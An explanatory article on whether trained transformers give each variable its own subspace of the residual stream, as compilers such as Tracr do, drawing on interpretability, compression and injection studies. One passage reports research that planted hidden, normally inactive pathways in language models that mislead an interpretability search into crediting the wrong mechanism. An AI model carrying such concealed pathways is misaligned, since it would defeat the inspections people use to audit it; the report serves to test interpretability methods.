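# Do Trained Transformers Allocate the Residual Stream Like Compiled Programs?

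## What is the residual stream, and what would count as allocating it like a program?

A transformer, the type of neural network behind nearly all current language models, takes in text as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and predicts the next token. It keeps one vector (a list of numbers) for each position in the text. Each layer computes something from these vectors and adds the result to them. Researchers call the running total at a position the residual stream. One layer's results can reach a later layer only through this stream.

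A computer program keeps its variables apart by giving each one an address. A transformer can do the same with its residual stream. *Tracr* (Lindner, Kramár and colleagues, 2023) describes a compiler that turns a written program into transformer weights and reserves a separate part of the stream for each variable. Training on data doesn't impose this arrangement. A trained model's stream might still come to resemble a memory with addresses, or it might be much messier. Which of these is true affects how far we can inspect a model by looking up a given variable in a given place.

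### One shared vector per token

GPT-2 small, an OpenAI model from 2019 that interpretability researchers still use heavily, has vectors of d = 768 numbers. The larger research model Pythia-6.9B has d = 4,096. An embedding matrix supplies the starting vector h for each token. Every layer then contains two blocks, attention and a multilayer perceptron (MLP), and each block computes an update u and adds it:

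h ← h + u

After the last layer, an unembedding matrix converts h into a score, or logit, for every token in the vocabulary. No step overwrites h, so at any depth it exactly equals the token and position embeddings plus the sum of everything earlier components have written (Wang, 2026, *The Communication Map of a Transformer*).

An attention head moves information between positions. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) describes this as two operations. The query-key part compares the vector at the current position with the vectors up to that point and gives each a weight, which determines how much the head reads from each position. The output-value part multiplies those vectors by a matrix and sums the results in proportion to the weights, which determines what the head copies and the directions it writes to. That matrix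 first reduces each vector to the head's width, which is 64 numbers in GPT-2 small, so a single head can write into at most 64 of the 768 dimensions.

An MLP block consists of neurons, 3,072 per layer in GPT-2 small. Each neuron computes how much of h lies along one direction, applies a nonlinear function to that number, and adds the result to the residual stream along another direction.

A normalization step rescales the copy of the stream that each component reads. LayerNorm subtracts the mean of the coordinates, divides by their standard deviation, multiplies each coordinate by a learned gain and adds a learned offset. Many newer models use RMSNorm, which skips the mean subtraction and divides by the root mean square. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) points out that everything except the division can merge into the neighbouring weights.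 A read is then a fixed linear map, apart from division by one number that depends on the whole vector.

The idea of the stream as shared memory comes from the same work, in which Elhage and colleagues described the stream as a communication channel and its dimensions as something like memory or bandwidth. Heads operate on small subspaces, so two of them can write to different places and never interact. As in a program's memory, whatever a layer adds stays there until another layer removes it. They also noted that the stream must be crowded. An MLP layer typically has four times as many neurons as the stream has dimensions, so by halfway through a 50-layer model, about a hundred neurons have written to the stream for every dimension it has. Their detailed analysis covered only attention-only models of at most two layers, so the memory picture is a way to think about layout in large models,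 not a measurement of it.

### Directions, subspaces and angles

A direction is a vector of length one. To store the value 3 along a direction p, a component adds 3p to the stream. To read the value back, a later component takes the dot product of the stream with p, which gives the length of the stream's projection onto p. Suppose variable A has the value 3 along p and variable B has the value 5 along q, so that h = 3p + 5q. Reading A gives

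h·p = 3 + 5 cos θ

where θ is the angle between p and q. If the directions are orthogonal, the cosine is 0 and the reader gets exactly 3. If the cosine is 0.2, an angle of about 78 degrees, the reader gets 4. The surplus of 1 is interference, and it grows with B: were B equal to 50, the same read would return 13.

Overlap need not cause an error, though. A reader could use the corrected vector (p − 0.2q)/0.96, whose dot product with p is 1 and with q is 0, and it would recover 3 whatever the value of B. If p and q were at right angles, the reader could use p itself without a correction. The correction amplifies noise slightly, and an exact correction is no longer possible in general once a model represents more features than the stream has dimensions, a situation researchers call superposition.

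A variable with many possible values may need several directions. A subspace is the set of all vectors built from a few chosen directions, and its dimension is the number of those directions that are independent. The rank of a matrix is the dimension of the subspace its outputs fill. Singular value decomposition breaks any matrix into a sum of steps, each of which measures the input along one direction, multiplies the result by a gain and writes it along another direction. The input directions with sizeable gains span a component's read subspace, and the corresponding output directions span its write subspace.

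Principal angles measure how two subspaces lie relative to each other. The first is the smallest angle between a direction in one subspace and a direction in the other. Each later angle is the smallest between directions at right angles to those already chosen in their own subspaces. The cosines of these angles are 1 and 1 for two identical planes, 0 and 0 for two orthogonal planes, and 1 and a number below 1 for two planes that share only a single line.

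### Why coordinates are the wrong thing to check

The residual stream's coordinates are largely arbitrary, so we can't test for program-like allocation by checking whether variable A sits in, say, coordinate 17. *SliceGPT* (Ashkboos, Gennari do Nascimento et al., 2024) proved this for transformers with RMSNorm. Suppose we apply any rotation Q to the embedding and to every matrix that writes to the stream, and apply its inverse to every matrix that reads from the stream. Each stream vector h becomes hQ. Because rotation preserves length, normalization gives the same result as before, only rotated, and the next reading matrix undoes the rotation. Every attention weight, neuron activation and logit stays the same, but a typical rotation spreads a value that occupied one coordinate over all of them, with roughly 1/√d of its size in each.

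Elhage, Lasenby and Olah (2023), in *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream*, found that random rotations of the residual stream barely changed the loss of a trained model with 200 million parameters. *Polymorphism Is Rotation* (2026) proposes that separately trained models of one architecture compute the same function up to a rotation of the stream. If that is even roughly right, comparing these models coordinate by coordinate would show total disagreement, even though they differ only in their choice of coordinates.

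There are exceptions. The learned gains in RMSNorm act on coordinates one at a time, and LayerNorm's mean subtraction singles out the direction whose entries are all equal. *Signed-Permutation Coordinate Transport for RMSNorm Transformers* (Sweeney, 2026) showed that when distinct gains are left in place, the only rotations that preserve the function are those that reorder coordinates and flip signs. With LayerNorm, the signs must all flip together. Folding the gains into adjacent weights restores the full freedom. The optimizer also matters, because rotating the parameters, training, and rotating back gives the same model under plain gradient descent but a different one under the common optimizer Adam, as *adam optimizer causes privileged basis in transformer* explains.

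In a model with normalization, the angle between two stored variables is a fact about the model, although their coordinates are arbitrary. Without normalization, angles would be arbitrary too, because one could stretch the stream in some directions and compensate in the weights. Normalization prevents this because it divides by the stream's length, which stretching changes.

### How much overlap chance produces

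Two random directions in d dimensions have an expected squared cosine of 1/d. If we choose axes so that the first direction lies along axis 1, the squared cosine is the square of the second direction's first coordinate. The second direction's squared coordinates add up to 1, and by symmetry each has the same expected value, 1/d. A typical cosine is therefore about 0.036 in GPT-2 small and 0.016 in Pythia-6.9B, so we should expect variables to be nearly orthogonal even without any allocation.

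A cosine of 0.2, however, is large by this standard. Wang calculated that chance would produce only about 14 pairs with a cosine of at least 0.2 or at most −0.2 among the roughly 620 million pairs of neurons in GPT-2 small. Small overlaps also add up. A hundred other variables of size 1, stored along random directions in 768 dimensions, would together change the value read for one variable by about 0.36.

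For whole components the usual measure is the composition score, which Elhage and colleagues introduced for pairs of heads. With W for the matrix that writes and R for the matrix that reads, it is

C = ‖RW‖ / (‖R‖ ‖W‖)

where ‖·‖ is the square root of the sum of squared entries. Wang proved that C² also averages exactly 1/d under a random relative rotation, whatever the shapes of the two matrices. A score well above chance means that the reader lies along the directions in which the writer writes. A score well below it means that training has pushed the two apart.

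Principal angles need a different baseline because larger subspaces overlap more by chance. For two random k-dimensional subspaces of a d-dimensional stream, the average squared cosine is k/d. *Subspace Crystallization in Grokking* (2026) compared 11-dimensional subspaces of a 128-dimensional stream, where chance gives a mean cosine below 0.3. The measured means between attention output and MLP input were 0.84 to 0.95 in runs that never went from memorizing to generalizing, as high as in the runs that did. High alignment therefore shows that two components share a subspace, but not that they have learned a clean algorithm.

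### Weights, activations and interventions

Weights show what components could communicate. Researchers can compute composition scores and singular value decompositions from the weights without any input text, which lets them cover a whole model, but a channel found this way may carry nothing on real text.

To find out what information the stream holds, a researcher runs the model on many inputs, records the stream's activations and trains a probe, usually a linear classifier, to predict a variable from them. A successful probe shows that the information is present at that depth, but not that any later component uses it. *A Framework for Task-Agnostic Counterfactual Fairness in Transformers through Activation Steering* (2026) makes the same distinction, treating probing as a measure of correlation and patching as a test for a causal role.

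Interventions such as ablation, which removes part of the internal state, show what the model uses. Researchers ablate a subspace by subtracting the stream's projection onto it, and a head or neuron by replacing its output with zero, its average, or its value on another input. Zero is an arbitrary choice, as *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024) notes, and can push the model far from its normal states. Using the average removes only the information that varies across the inputs being averaged.

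Patching is more selective. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) gives the example of running a model on "The Louvre is in", saving its activations, then running it on "The Colosseum is in" with one component's activation replaced by the saved value. If the prediction moves from Rome towards Paris, that component carries information about the landmark. The patch doesn't affect language or grammar, because the prompts share both. Patching a corrupted value into a normal run tests whether the component is necessary for the behaviour, and the reverse patch tests whether it is sufficient. The two tests can disagree. If either of two heads can produce the behaviour alone, corrupting one changes nothing, and a researcher who ran only the first test would wrongly call that head unused.

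A successful patch can also mislead. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) reports that interventions often produce internal states that never occur naturally. Such a state may produce the expected answer through a pathway that the model does not normally use. In *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, Liu and Chen (2026) planted pathways of this kind in four language models and kept them inactive on every ordinary test prompt. They then ran distributed alignment search, which optimizes for directions whose replacement changes the answer. For three of the four kinds of pathway they planted, 81 to 100 percent of the method's successes on a pronoun task depended mainly on the planted pathways.

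It is less clear how often this happens in ordinary models. Liu and Chen found signs of it in at most 0.8 percent of successes in unmodified GPT-2 and Pythia models, but in about 30 percent in one restricted search on subject-verb agreement in Qwen2.5-7B. Their check detects only neurons outside their normal range. This is a concern for claims about layout, because a search that finds a "subspace for A" may have found a place where A can be injected rather than the place where the model stores it.

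### Five properties of a compiled layout

A compiled layout has five properties, and a trained model could have some without the others. For instance, if every layer rotated all the variables together, they would stay orthogonal to each other, but their directions would change at every layer.

Separation means that each variable has its own subspace, which shares no direction with the others. We can test this for two variables, A and B, by patching A's subspace with its value from another input. Behaviour that depends on A should follow the new value, and behaviour that depends on B should not change. Patching B's subspace should do the reverse. A principal cosine of 1 between the two subspaces would refute separation, as would finding that no patch can change A without changing B.

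Orthogonality is a stricter property that requires the subspaces to be at right angles. A compiler produces cosines of exactly zero. In a trained model, cosines reliably below chance would be evidence of orthogonality, and cosines well above chance would be evidence against it. Chance-level cosines wouldn't settle the question, because even random directions in a high-dimensional space are nearly orthogonal. Ablation is a second way to check. In the example with a cosine of 0.2, deleting direction p removes part of B as well as A, so the value read for B falls from 5 to 4.8.

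Fixed location means that a variable occupies the same subspace at every depth. Researchers can test this by training a probe at an early layer and applying it unchanged at a later one. If it fails where a probe trained at the later layer succeeds, the information is still there but has moved. *Why Linear Interpretability Works* (2026) argues that features passing through linear interfaces must occupy invariant subspaces, because the same weights serve every position and context. This is a theoretical reason to expect some stability, but each layer has its own weights, so a component could still read a value in one subspace and write it in another.

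Restricted access means that few components write to a variable's subspace and few read from it. We can identify candidate components by comparing their composition scores with the 1/d baseline, then ablate them to see which ones matter, one at a time or in groups where backups are likely. Finding dozens of components with real effects on the same subspace would count against restricted access.

Preserved contents means that later layers neither alter a stored value nor drown it out. Layers only add to the stream, so a value changes only if a later component writes along the same directions. Comparing the projection just after the write with the projection some layers later detects such a change. This comparison misses drowning out, which happens when the value stays constant while the rest of the stream grows. Normalization divides by the length of the whole vector, so a value of 3 makes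 up a tenth of what the next component reads when that length is 30, but only a hundredth when it is 300. Testing for preservation therefore also requires measuring the value's share of the normalized vector and patching the value at the later depth to see whether it still affects the output.

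## What layout does a compiler use, and does it survive gradient descent?

A compiler can guarantee all five layout properties because it sets every weight, and Tracr, the compiler by Lindner and colleagues, does so. It compiles programs written in RASP (Restricted Access Sequence Processing), a small language that Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav designed in 2021 to describe what a transformer can compute.

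A RASP variable holds one value for every position of the input. On the input "hello", the built-in variable tokens is the list h, e, l, l, o, and indices is 0, 1, 2, 3, 4. Elementwise instructions, which correspond roughly to MLP blocks, act on each position separately. For example, 3*indices gives 0, 3, 6, 9, 12. Two instructions, select and aggregate, move information between positions and together correspond to an attention head. The select instruction compares a variable at each position with a variable at every position and records which pairs meet a condition. For each position, aggregate then averages a third variable over the positions that met the condition. If that variable's values are 10, 20 and 30 and the first two positions are selected for a given position, that position receives 15.

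RASP describes only part of what language models do. In a RASP program, each position either attends to another position or doesn't, and the program returns a definite result at each position. A language model instead makes some next tokens more likely and others less likely. A compiled layout therefore stores definite facts, such as "this token is an x", while a trained model may need to store information that varies by degree.

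### How Tracr builds the stream

Tracr traces the program into a graph, with the input tokens and positions as sources and the output variable at the end. It then works out which values each variable can take, which is possible because the vocabulary and input length are finite. A categorical variable with k possible values gets k dimensions and a one-hot code, with a 1 in the dimension for the current value and 0 in the rest. A numerical variable gets one dimension, and its value is the coordinate along it. The programmer chooses between the two codes. Tracr's estimate of the possible values can include some that never occur, so some dimensions of a one-hot code may always be 0.

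The third step separately turns each operation into an MLP block or an attention head from a hand-built library. MLP blocks act as lookup tables for categorical variables and as piecewise approximations for numerical ones. A head's query-key matrix responds only to the two variables that select compares, and its output-value matrix copies only the variable that aggregate averages. Softmax, the function that turns attention scores into weights, makes the weights sum to 1, so a real head can't attend to nothing. Tracr solves this with a mandatory beginning-of-sequence token, BOS. Selected positions score 1, unselected positions score 0, and BOS scores 0.5. Tracr multiplies these scores by 100 before the softmax, so the weight divides almost evenly among the selected positions, or goes to BOS if there are none.

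The fourth step assigns the blocks to layers. Each block has to come after the blocks it depends on, and attention and MLP blocks have to alternate. Finding the smallest model that meets these constraints is a hard combinatorial problem, so Tracr uses heuristics that give a correct arrangement but sometimes use more layers than necessary.

Tracr creates the layout in its fifth step. It builds the residual stream as the direct sum of the spaces that the components read and write, so their dimensions add up and no two spaces share a direction. Each variable has its own orthogonal block throughout the network. The block is zero until a layer computes the variable, and then it holds the result until the output because no other operation writes there. The layout therefore provides separation, orthogonality, fixed location and preserved contents, and each block has exactly one writer and only the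 readers that the program names.

Up to this point the model is expressed in Craft, an intermediate language with labeled dimensions. In the last step, Tracr merges parallel heads and parallel MLP blocks, splits the attention matrices into the standard four, and pads everything to fit a decoder-only transformer. The resulting model differs from the standard design only in having no normalization.

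### Fourteen dimensions for one small program

Lindner and colleagues use `frac_prevs` as their running example. This program computes, at each position, the fraction of tokens so far that are "x". The first of its three lines, `is_x = (tokens == "x")`, marks the x tokens. The second selects, for each position, all positions up to and including it. The third averages `is_x` over that selection.

The compiled model's residual stream has 14 dimensions. Twelve hold input embeddings, including one for each letter in the vocabulary, one for BOS, a one-hot block for position, and a dimension called "one" that always contains 1, which MLP layers use as a constant. The other two hold is_x and frac_prevs. On the input BOS, x, a, c, x, the stream ends up as follows.

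| Dimension | x | a | c | x |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| tokens:x | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| tokens:a | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| tokens:b | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| tokens:c | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| tokens:bos | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| position block | 1 in slot 0 | 1 in slot 1 | 1 in slot 2 | 1 in slot 3 |
| one | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| is_x | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| frac_prevs | 1 | 1/2 | 1/3 | 1/2 |

The embedding fills every row except the last two. The first attention layer does nothing and exists only because the architecture begins with one. The first MLP layer reads the token and writes 1 into is_x at both x positions. The second attention layer compares positions, averages is_x and writes the fractions into frac_prevs. The last MLP layer does nothing, and the output layer reads frac_prevs.

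Composition scores in this model are as extreme as they can be. The MLP layer writes only to the is_x dimension, and the output-value part of the second attention layer reads only that dimension, so the score between them is exactly 1. The query-key part of the same layer reads the dimensions for positions, BOS and "one", so its score with the MLP layer is exactly 0. Two random matrices in 14 dimensions would score about 0.27.

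This tidy layout uses many dimensions. After the second attention layer, only frac_prevs still matters, but the other 13 dimensions stay reserved. Variables that combine others need even more dimensions. A Tracr selector can compare only two variables, so a program that needs to match on two pairs at once has to build variables whose values are themselves pairs. If each member has ten possible values, a pair takes 100 dimensions. Lindner and colleagues list this inefficiency among Tracr's limitations and expect real models to use a more compressed representation and reuse dimensions. They also call Tracr's alignment with individual coordinates unrealistic, though rotating the finished model would remove it.

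### Other compilers, other layouts

Tracr's layout is one choice among several, which matters when deciding what to look for in a trained model. *Mechanisms of Symbol Processing for In-Context Learning in Transformer Networks* (Smolensky, Fernandez and colleagues, 2024) describes a compiler for a language called PSL, which also gives each variable its own orthogonal block, or register. (Friedman and colleagues' Transformer Programs, which learn their weights by gradient descent, have a similar block structure built in.) A PSL program is a series of rules, each with a condition and an action, and each rule becomes one attention layer. A Tracr operation always writes its result to a fresh subspace, whereas a PSL action can replace the contents of an existing register.

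One of their programs, for instance, completes patterns from an example in the prompt. It has a register that records which region of the prompt each symbol belongs to. The register first holds a placeholder, which later layers change to "example question" and then, for some symbols, to "example answer". The register uses the same dimensions throughout.

Overwriting a variable is awkward when layers can only add to the residual stream. Smolensky and colleagues have the layer add the new one-hot code at double strength, so the register briefly contains a 1 for the old value and a 2 for the new one. A normalization step then sets the largest entry in each register to 1 and clears the rest. Ordinary transformers have no such step, since LayerNorm and RMSNorm act on the whole vector. Smolensky and colleagues also give a second method that needs only addition, in which the layer reads the old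 value and then adds the new value minus the old one. This would explicitly erase the old value. The method also works when the variables lie along dense orthonormal directions, so that every coordinate contributes to every variable.

PSL therefore keeps separation, orthogonality and fixed location, but it doesn't preserve a register's contents, and a register can have many writers. If a value in a trained model disappears halfway through the network, that doesn't by itself make the model's layout unlike a program's, because ordinary programs routinely overwrite their variables.

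Compilers also differ in how many dimensions they give a variable. Pan, Ganesh and colleagues (2024), in *Can Transformers Reason Logically?*, built PARAT, a tool that turns NumPy-style code into transformer weights. They used it to make a model that solves 3-SAT, the problem of deciding whether some assignment of true and false satisfies a list of three-part conditions. The model represents position i by writing the number i into a single dimension, whereas a one-hot block for 1,000 positions would need 1,000 dimensions. The compact encoding makes the job of attention heads harder, because they have to distinguish neighbouring positions by length along one line instead of by direction. With this encoding, a yes-or-no linear probe can detect positions above 7 but can't pick out position 7 alone.

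Normalization forces another change. Suppose we added RMSNorm, with all gains equal to 1, to the frac_prevs model. The stream has a root mean square of about 0.55 at the final x and about 0.47 at c, where fewer entries are active. The stored fractions 1/2 and 1/3 would therefore reach the next component as 0.91 and 0.71, a ratio of 1.28 instead of 1.5. The address alone would no longer be enough to recover the value. But normalization rescales the constant dimension "one" by the same factor, so dividing the normalized frac_prevs by the normalized "one" gives back 1/2 and 1/3 exactly.

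Sah (2026), in *A CPU Inside an LLM*, uses this idea to compile circuits for models with RMSNorm. Each stored value v comes with a reference value r, and later components need the ratio v/r. The difficulty is that the MLP blocks in these models multiply and add but have no direct way to divide. They also lack constant offsets, and Sah proved that a single such block can't test whether a value exceeds a threshold if the scale of its input may be arbitrarily small, because its output shrinks at least with the square of that scale. The solution is a bank of neurons whose input weights grow exponentially, each about 1.73 times the one before. Rescaling the input slides it along this bank and leaves the total almost unchanged. The total approximates an integral:

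(12/π²) ∫ SiLU(−eᵘr) · (−eᵘv) du = v/r

Here SiLU is the activation function s/(1 + e⁻ˢ), and u runs over all real numbers. Substituting t = eᵘr turns the left side into (v/r) · (12/π²) ∫₀^∞ t/(eᵗ + 1) dt. This integral equals π²/12, so the left side equals v/r. With the chosen spacing, replacing the integral over u with an evenly spaced sum introduces a relative error below seven parts in a million.

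In this scheme, every component that reads a variable also reads the shared reference, so access is less restricted than in Tracr. In a trained model with normalization, a variable's meaning may therefore depend on its size relative to something stored elsewhere. Measuring the projection onto one subspace would then miss part of the encoding.

### What happens when gradient descent compresses the stream

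Lindner and colleagues also tested whether a compiled layout would persist when training compressed it into a smaller space. They took a compiled model with a D-dimensional stream and inserted a single D × d matrix W, where d is smaller than D. The model uses W each time it writes to the stream and the transpose of W each time it reads. They trained only W, for 300,000 steps, to minimize the sum of two errors: the difference between the compressed model's final output and the original's, and the difference between their outputs at each layer.

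Each row of W is the direction that one of the original dimensions receives in the smaller stream. If wᵢ is the row for dimension i, and hⱼ is the value that dimension j would have in the original model, then reading dimension i returns

hᵢ‖wᵢ‖² + Σ hⱼ(wᵢ·wⱼ), summed over all j other than i.

The second term is the interference from the other dimensions. A d-dimensional stream can hold at most d mutually orthogonal rows, so any others have to shrink to zero or overlap.

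For frac_prevs, the stream could shrink from 14 dimensions to 6 with essentially no loss of performance, but the model got worse below 6. Lindner and colleagues examined the dot products between rows in a model with d = 8. The three central variables, tokens:x, is_x and frac_prevs, mostly had dimensions to themselves. The model had dropped the variables for the letters a, b and c, which the program never needs to tell apart. The codes for different positions overlapped, as theories of superposition predict for features that are rarely active and never active together. Principal component analysis did not separate needed variables from unneeded ones in this way, because it keeps the directions of greatest variance whether or not the model uses them.

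The variables is_x and tokens:x also overlapped somewhat. They carry the same information, although is_x is filled in only after the first MLP layer. Tracr assigns space by name, so it gives two variables separate blocks even if they always agree. Gradient descent has no such rule, so the two could share space.

The experiment left gradient descent few choices, so it is limited evidence of how trained transformers arrange their streams. Every layer used the same W, so no variable could change direction between layers. The frozen weights fixed the list of variables and which components read and wrote each one. Training could change only the directions and lengths of W's rows. The result does support the claim that, when dimensions are scarce, a learned arrangement can give important variables nearly orthogonal directions while making the rest overlap or dropping them. The experiment did not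 test whether a network trained from random weights would form variables like is_x.

Even these tight constraints didn't preserve the compiled code in the second program, sort_unique, which sorts a list of distinct numbers. For each number, it counts how many others are smaller and stores the count as target_pos, the place where the number belongs. In the list 30, 10, 20, the target positions are 2, 0 and 1. Tracr counts with a head that always attends to BOS as well as to the w positions that hold smaller numbers, so BOS receives a weight of 1/(1 + w). The next MLP layer recovers w from that weight. A second attention layer then moves each number to its target position.

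The compressed version of this model sorted with nearly perfect accuracy, but its layer outputs had an average cosine similarity of only about 0.8 with those of the original. Lindner and colleagues traced the discrepancy to target_pos. The compiled model gives each possible target position its own dimension, whereas the compressed one appeared to use a single dimension and represent each position as a different value along it. Training had replaced a categorical code with a numerical one, even though half of the training objective penalized differences from the original layer outputs. Other weightings of the objective's two terms gave similar results.

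This is a problem for anyone who wants to use compressed models as test cases with known answers, because the compiler's labels no longer describe exactly what the model does. It is also the experiment's most informative result about layout. The same components still wrote and read the variable, but the number of dimensions it occupied and the geometry of its values had changed. The evidence comes from one variable in one program, in a stream too small for the original encoding. Lindner and colleagues did not train the layer weights of a compiled model at its full width, which would test more directly whether gradient descent preserves the layout when nothing forces it to change.

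### Compiled layouts inside pretrained models

A pretrained language model already uses its residual stream, so adding a compiled layout tests whether the two can coexist. In *Tracr-Injection*, Vergara-Browne and Soto (2025) used training to add compiled layouts to GPT-2 large. They compiled three programs with Tracr: one adds two whole numbers, one counts the x's in a string, and one checks whether each type of bracket balances, regardless of how the types interleave (Shuffle-Dyck).

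They ran the compiled model alongside GPT-2 and trained GPT-2 so that a learned linear map would turn its residual stream into the compiled model's, layer by layer. They didn't copy any compiled weights. Two other loss terms rewarded correct answers and kept the model's predictions on ordinary text close to those of the original GPT-2.

A model trained this way could still ignore the new variables and solve the task elsewhere in its residual stream. To discourage that, Vergara-Browne and Soto split the stream after the last aligned layer into its projection onto the learned subspace and the remainder, then swapped the remainders between examples in the same batch. Each swapped remainder still looked like part of a normal state but came from a different problem, so only the learned subspace could reliably carry the answer forward.

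The unmodified GPT-2 solved at most 0.1 percent of the test problems in each of the three tasks. After injection, accuracy was 99.9 percent on brackets, 99.2 percent on counting and 95.0 percent on addition. Perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, rose by less than half a percent on a separate corpus. The researchers could decode the program's variables from the stream using the compiled model's labels. Adding noise to the learned subspace reduced performance significantly more than adding noise along random directions, so the model was using that subspace.

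Ordinary fine-tuning without the compiled stream did slightly better on all three tasks, at 100.0, 99.8 and 99.7 percent, so the tasks didn't require the program's layout. GPT-2 adopted it because of the loss, which stayed in place throughout training. That loss required only that a linear map could recover the compiled variables. Such a map can exist when the underlying directions are not orthogonal, as the corrected reader in the previous section illustrated, so successful decoding doesn't show that the injected variables are orthogonal in GPT-2's own stream.

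Performance on unfamiliar inputs gives a better idea of whether the model had acquired the algorithm.

| Task | Unfamiliar input | Injection | Fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brackets | almost balanced | 96.6% | 75.3% |
| Brackets | three times as long | 98.5% | 88.6% |
| Brackets | an additional bracket type | 99.1% | 84.3% |
| Addition | cascading carries | 47.8% | 49.1% |
| Addition | four-digit numbers | 0.9% | 6.6% |
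| Addition | decimals | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Counting | only x's | 21.9% | 33.3% |
| Counting | three times as long | 2.8% | 3.5% |
| Counting | y replaced by z | 4.6% | 3.0% |

Injection helped considerably with brackets. On addition and counting, it did the same as or worse than fine-tuning, except for a small gain when z replaced y. The compiled programs can't handle some of these inputs, so not every failure counts against the method. But Vergara-Browne and Soto conclude that on inputs far from the training data, the model probably no longer represents the same variables. In a compiled model, the weights guarantee that a subspace has the same meaning for every valid input. In the injected model, the subspace had the right contents where the training data had enforced them, but less reliably elsewhere. Variables that researchers identify in a trained model using a narrow set of prompts could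 be similarly unreliable on other prompts.

Sah, by contrast, calculated the new weights without any training. The circuits perform exact addition, subtraction and multiplication on numbers of up to six digits inside two existing language models, IBM's Granite 4.2 3B and Alibaba's Qwen 3.5 4B. Both models have residual streams of 2,560 dimensions. Sah put the compiled variables in new dimensions, adding 1,140 to Granite and 2,555 to Qwen, which nearly doubled Qwen's width.

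The share of 1,200 arithmetic problems where the model's answer began with the correct number rose from 15.7 to 97.1 percent in Granite and from 47.3 to 99.5 percent in Qwen. Perplexity on ordinary text stayed the same to two decimal places in both models. The new weights never connect an original dimension with an added one, so the two parts of the stream affect each other only through normalization, which divides both by the same number. The circuit can also run as a separate module beside the original model.

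RMSNorm, the single point of contact, still needed a correction. It averages over all dimensions, so adding many nearly empty ones lowers the average and makes every original value too large. Sah corrected this by multiplying the original gains by √(d/(d + K)), where d is the old width and K is the number of added dimensions. For Granite the factor is about 0.83. Without this correction, perplexity on one test set rose from 42 to 82 in Granite and from 30 to 276 in Qwen. The layout also had to follow the coordinate axes, because the learned gains act on each coordinate individually. A version rotated by 30 degrees raised perplexity above 100 million and got no arithmetic right.

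Sah also tried fitting the circuit into Granite's existing 2,560 dimensions by clearing space for it, again without retraining. Clearing a set of coordinates raised perplexity from 14.3 to 44,801. Clearing a subspace chosen by singular value decomposition was less destructive, but still raised perplexity to 1,743. The circuit worked in that subspace, with 97.5 percent of answers beginning with the correct number, but the language model could no longer function without the cleared space.

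Sah also gives a theoretical reason to expect damage. If the stream varies in every direction, clearing any K dimensions must remove some variance, at least as much as the K least variable directions contain. This is weak evidence of a full memory, since a direction can vary without any later component using it. The jump in perplexity is stronger evidence, because it shows that much of the cleared space mattered to the predictions. Tracr's streams, by contrast, contain whole blocks that the model no longer needs by the later layers. But the Granite test removed 1,140 dimensions at once, about 45 percent of the stream, at every depth and without giving the model a chance to adapt. Granite might still have room for a program the size of frac_prevs, which needs only 14 dimensions.

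## Do transformers trained on small synthetic tasks give each variable its own subspace?

The Tracr experiments began with a compiled layout, so they can't show whether training would produce one on its own. Researchers can test this more directly by training an ordinary transformer on synthetic data that they generate from hidden variables of their choosing. They then know what the model has to track and can look for it in the residual stream. Some of the best evidence for a program-like layout comes from these experiments.

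### Two ways to track five hidden processes

Shai, Amdahl-Culleton and colleagues (2026), in *Transformers learn factored representations*, generated their training data from five random processes running side by side. Three are Mess3 processes, each with three hidden states. At each step, a Mess3 process stays in its state with probability 0.7 or moves to one of the other two, with probability 0.15 each. It then emits one of three symbols, which matches its new state 60 percent of the time. The other two, called Bloch Walks, each emit one of four symbols per step. Their hidden states are more complicated, but two numbers still capture everything in a Bloch Walk's past that helps predict its future.

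At each step, the researchers combined the five symbols into a single token. There are 3 × 3 × 3 × 4 × 4 = 432 combinations, and a beginning-of-sequence marker brings the vocabulary to 433. Token 347 might stand for the symbols 2, 1, 2, 0 and 3, but the model receives only arbitrary token numbers and learns to predict the next one.

To predict well, the transformer has to infer the hidden states. For a Mess3 process, the best summary of the past is a belief state, which is a probability for each of the three hidden states. The probabilities sum to 1, so only two can vary freely. Shai, Riechers and others had found in 2024 that transformers represent belief states linearly in the residual stream.

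With five processes, there are two natural ways to store the beliefs. A joint code stores one probability for each combination of hidden states, which takes 3⁵ = 243 numbers, of which 242 can vary freely. A factored code stores the five beliefs separately, each in its own two-dimensional subspace, for a total of 10 dimensions. The factored code resembles Tracr's layout, with beliefs in place of definite values.

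A smaller case shows what the factored code can lose. Suppose that, given the evidence so far, hidden switch A is on with probability 0.8 and hidden switch B with probability 0.6. The factored code stores these two numbers, while the joint code stores the probabilities of all four combinations. If the switches are independent, those probabilities are 0.48, 0.32, 0.12 and 0.08, which can be calculated from the two numbers, so the factored code loses nothing. But if we know only that both switches are in the same position, the factored code stores 0.5 for each, just as it would if we knew nothing.

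The factored code is therefore lossless only if the beliefs stay independent as new tokens arrive. Shai and colleagues call the condition for this conditional independence. For each token x, a matrix T⁽ˣ⁾ gives the probability that the processes emit x while moving from one combination of hidden states to another. The condition is that this matrix is a tensor product of five smaller ones, which means that its entries are products of their entries:

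T⁽ˣ⁾ = T₁⁽ˣ⁾ ⊗ T₂⁽ˣ⁾ ⊗ … ⊗ T₅⁽ˣ⁾

If the row vector ηₙ is the current belief about process n, then

(η₁ ⊗ … ⊗ η₅) T⁽ˣ⁾ = η₁T₁⁽ˣ⁾ ⊗ … ⊗ η₅T₅⁽ˣ⁾

The model can therefore update each belief with its own matrix and rescale it without using the other four. Beliefs that start out independent stay independent. This holds even if the processes influence each other, as long as they do so only through the symbols they emit, because the token determines those symbols.

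### Eleven dimensions, nearly at right angles

The main model had four layers and a 120-dimensional stream, and was trained on eight-token sequences. Shai and colleagues estimated how many dimensions the model used by counting the principal components (orthogonal directions of greatest variance) needed to account for 95 percent of the variance in the stream after the last layer. The count was about 100 before training and 11 afterwards. The same measure would give 10 for the factored code and 135 for the joint code. A linear map could recover all five beliefs from the stream.

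The joint code needs 242 dimensions, so this model, with a 120-dimensional stream, had to compress its beliefs somehow. Models with 480 dimensions are more informative because they had room for the joint code, yet they also ended up close to the factored prediction. So did models trained on sequences of 33 and 101 tokens.

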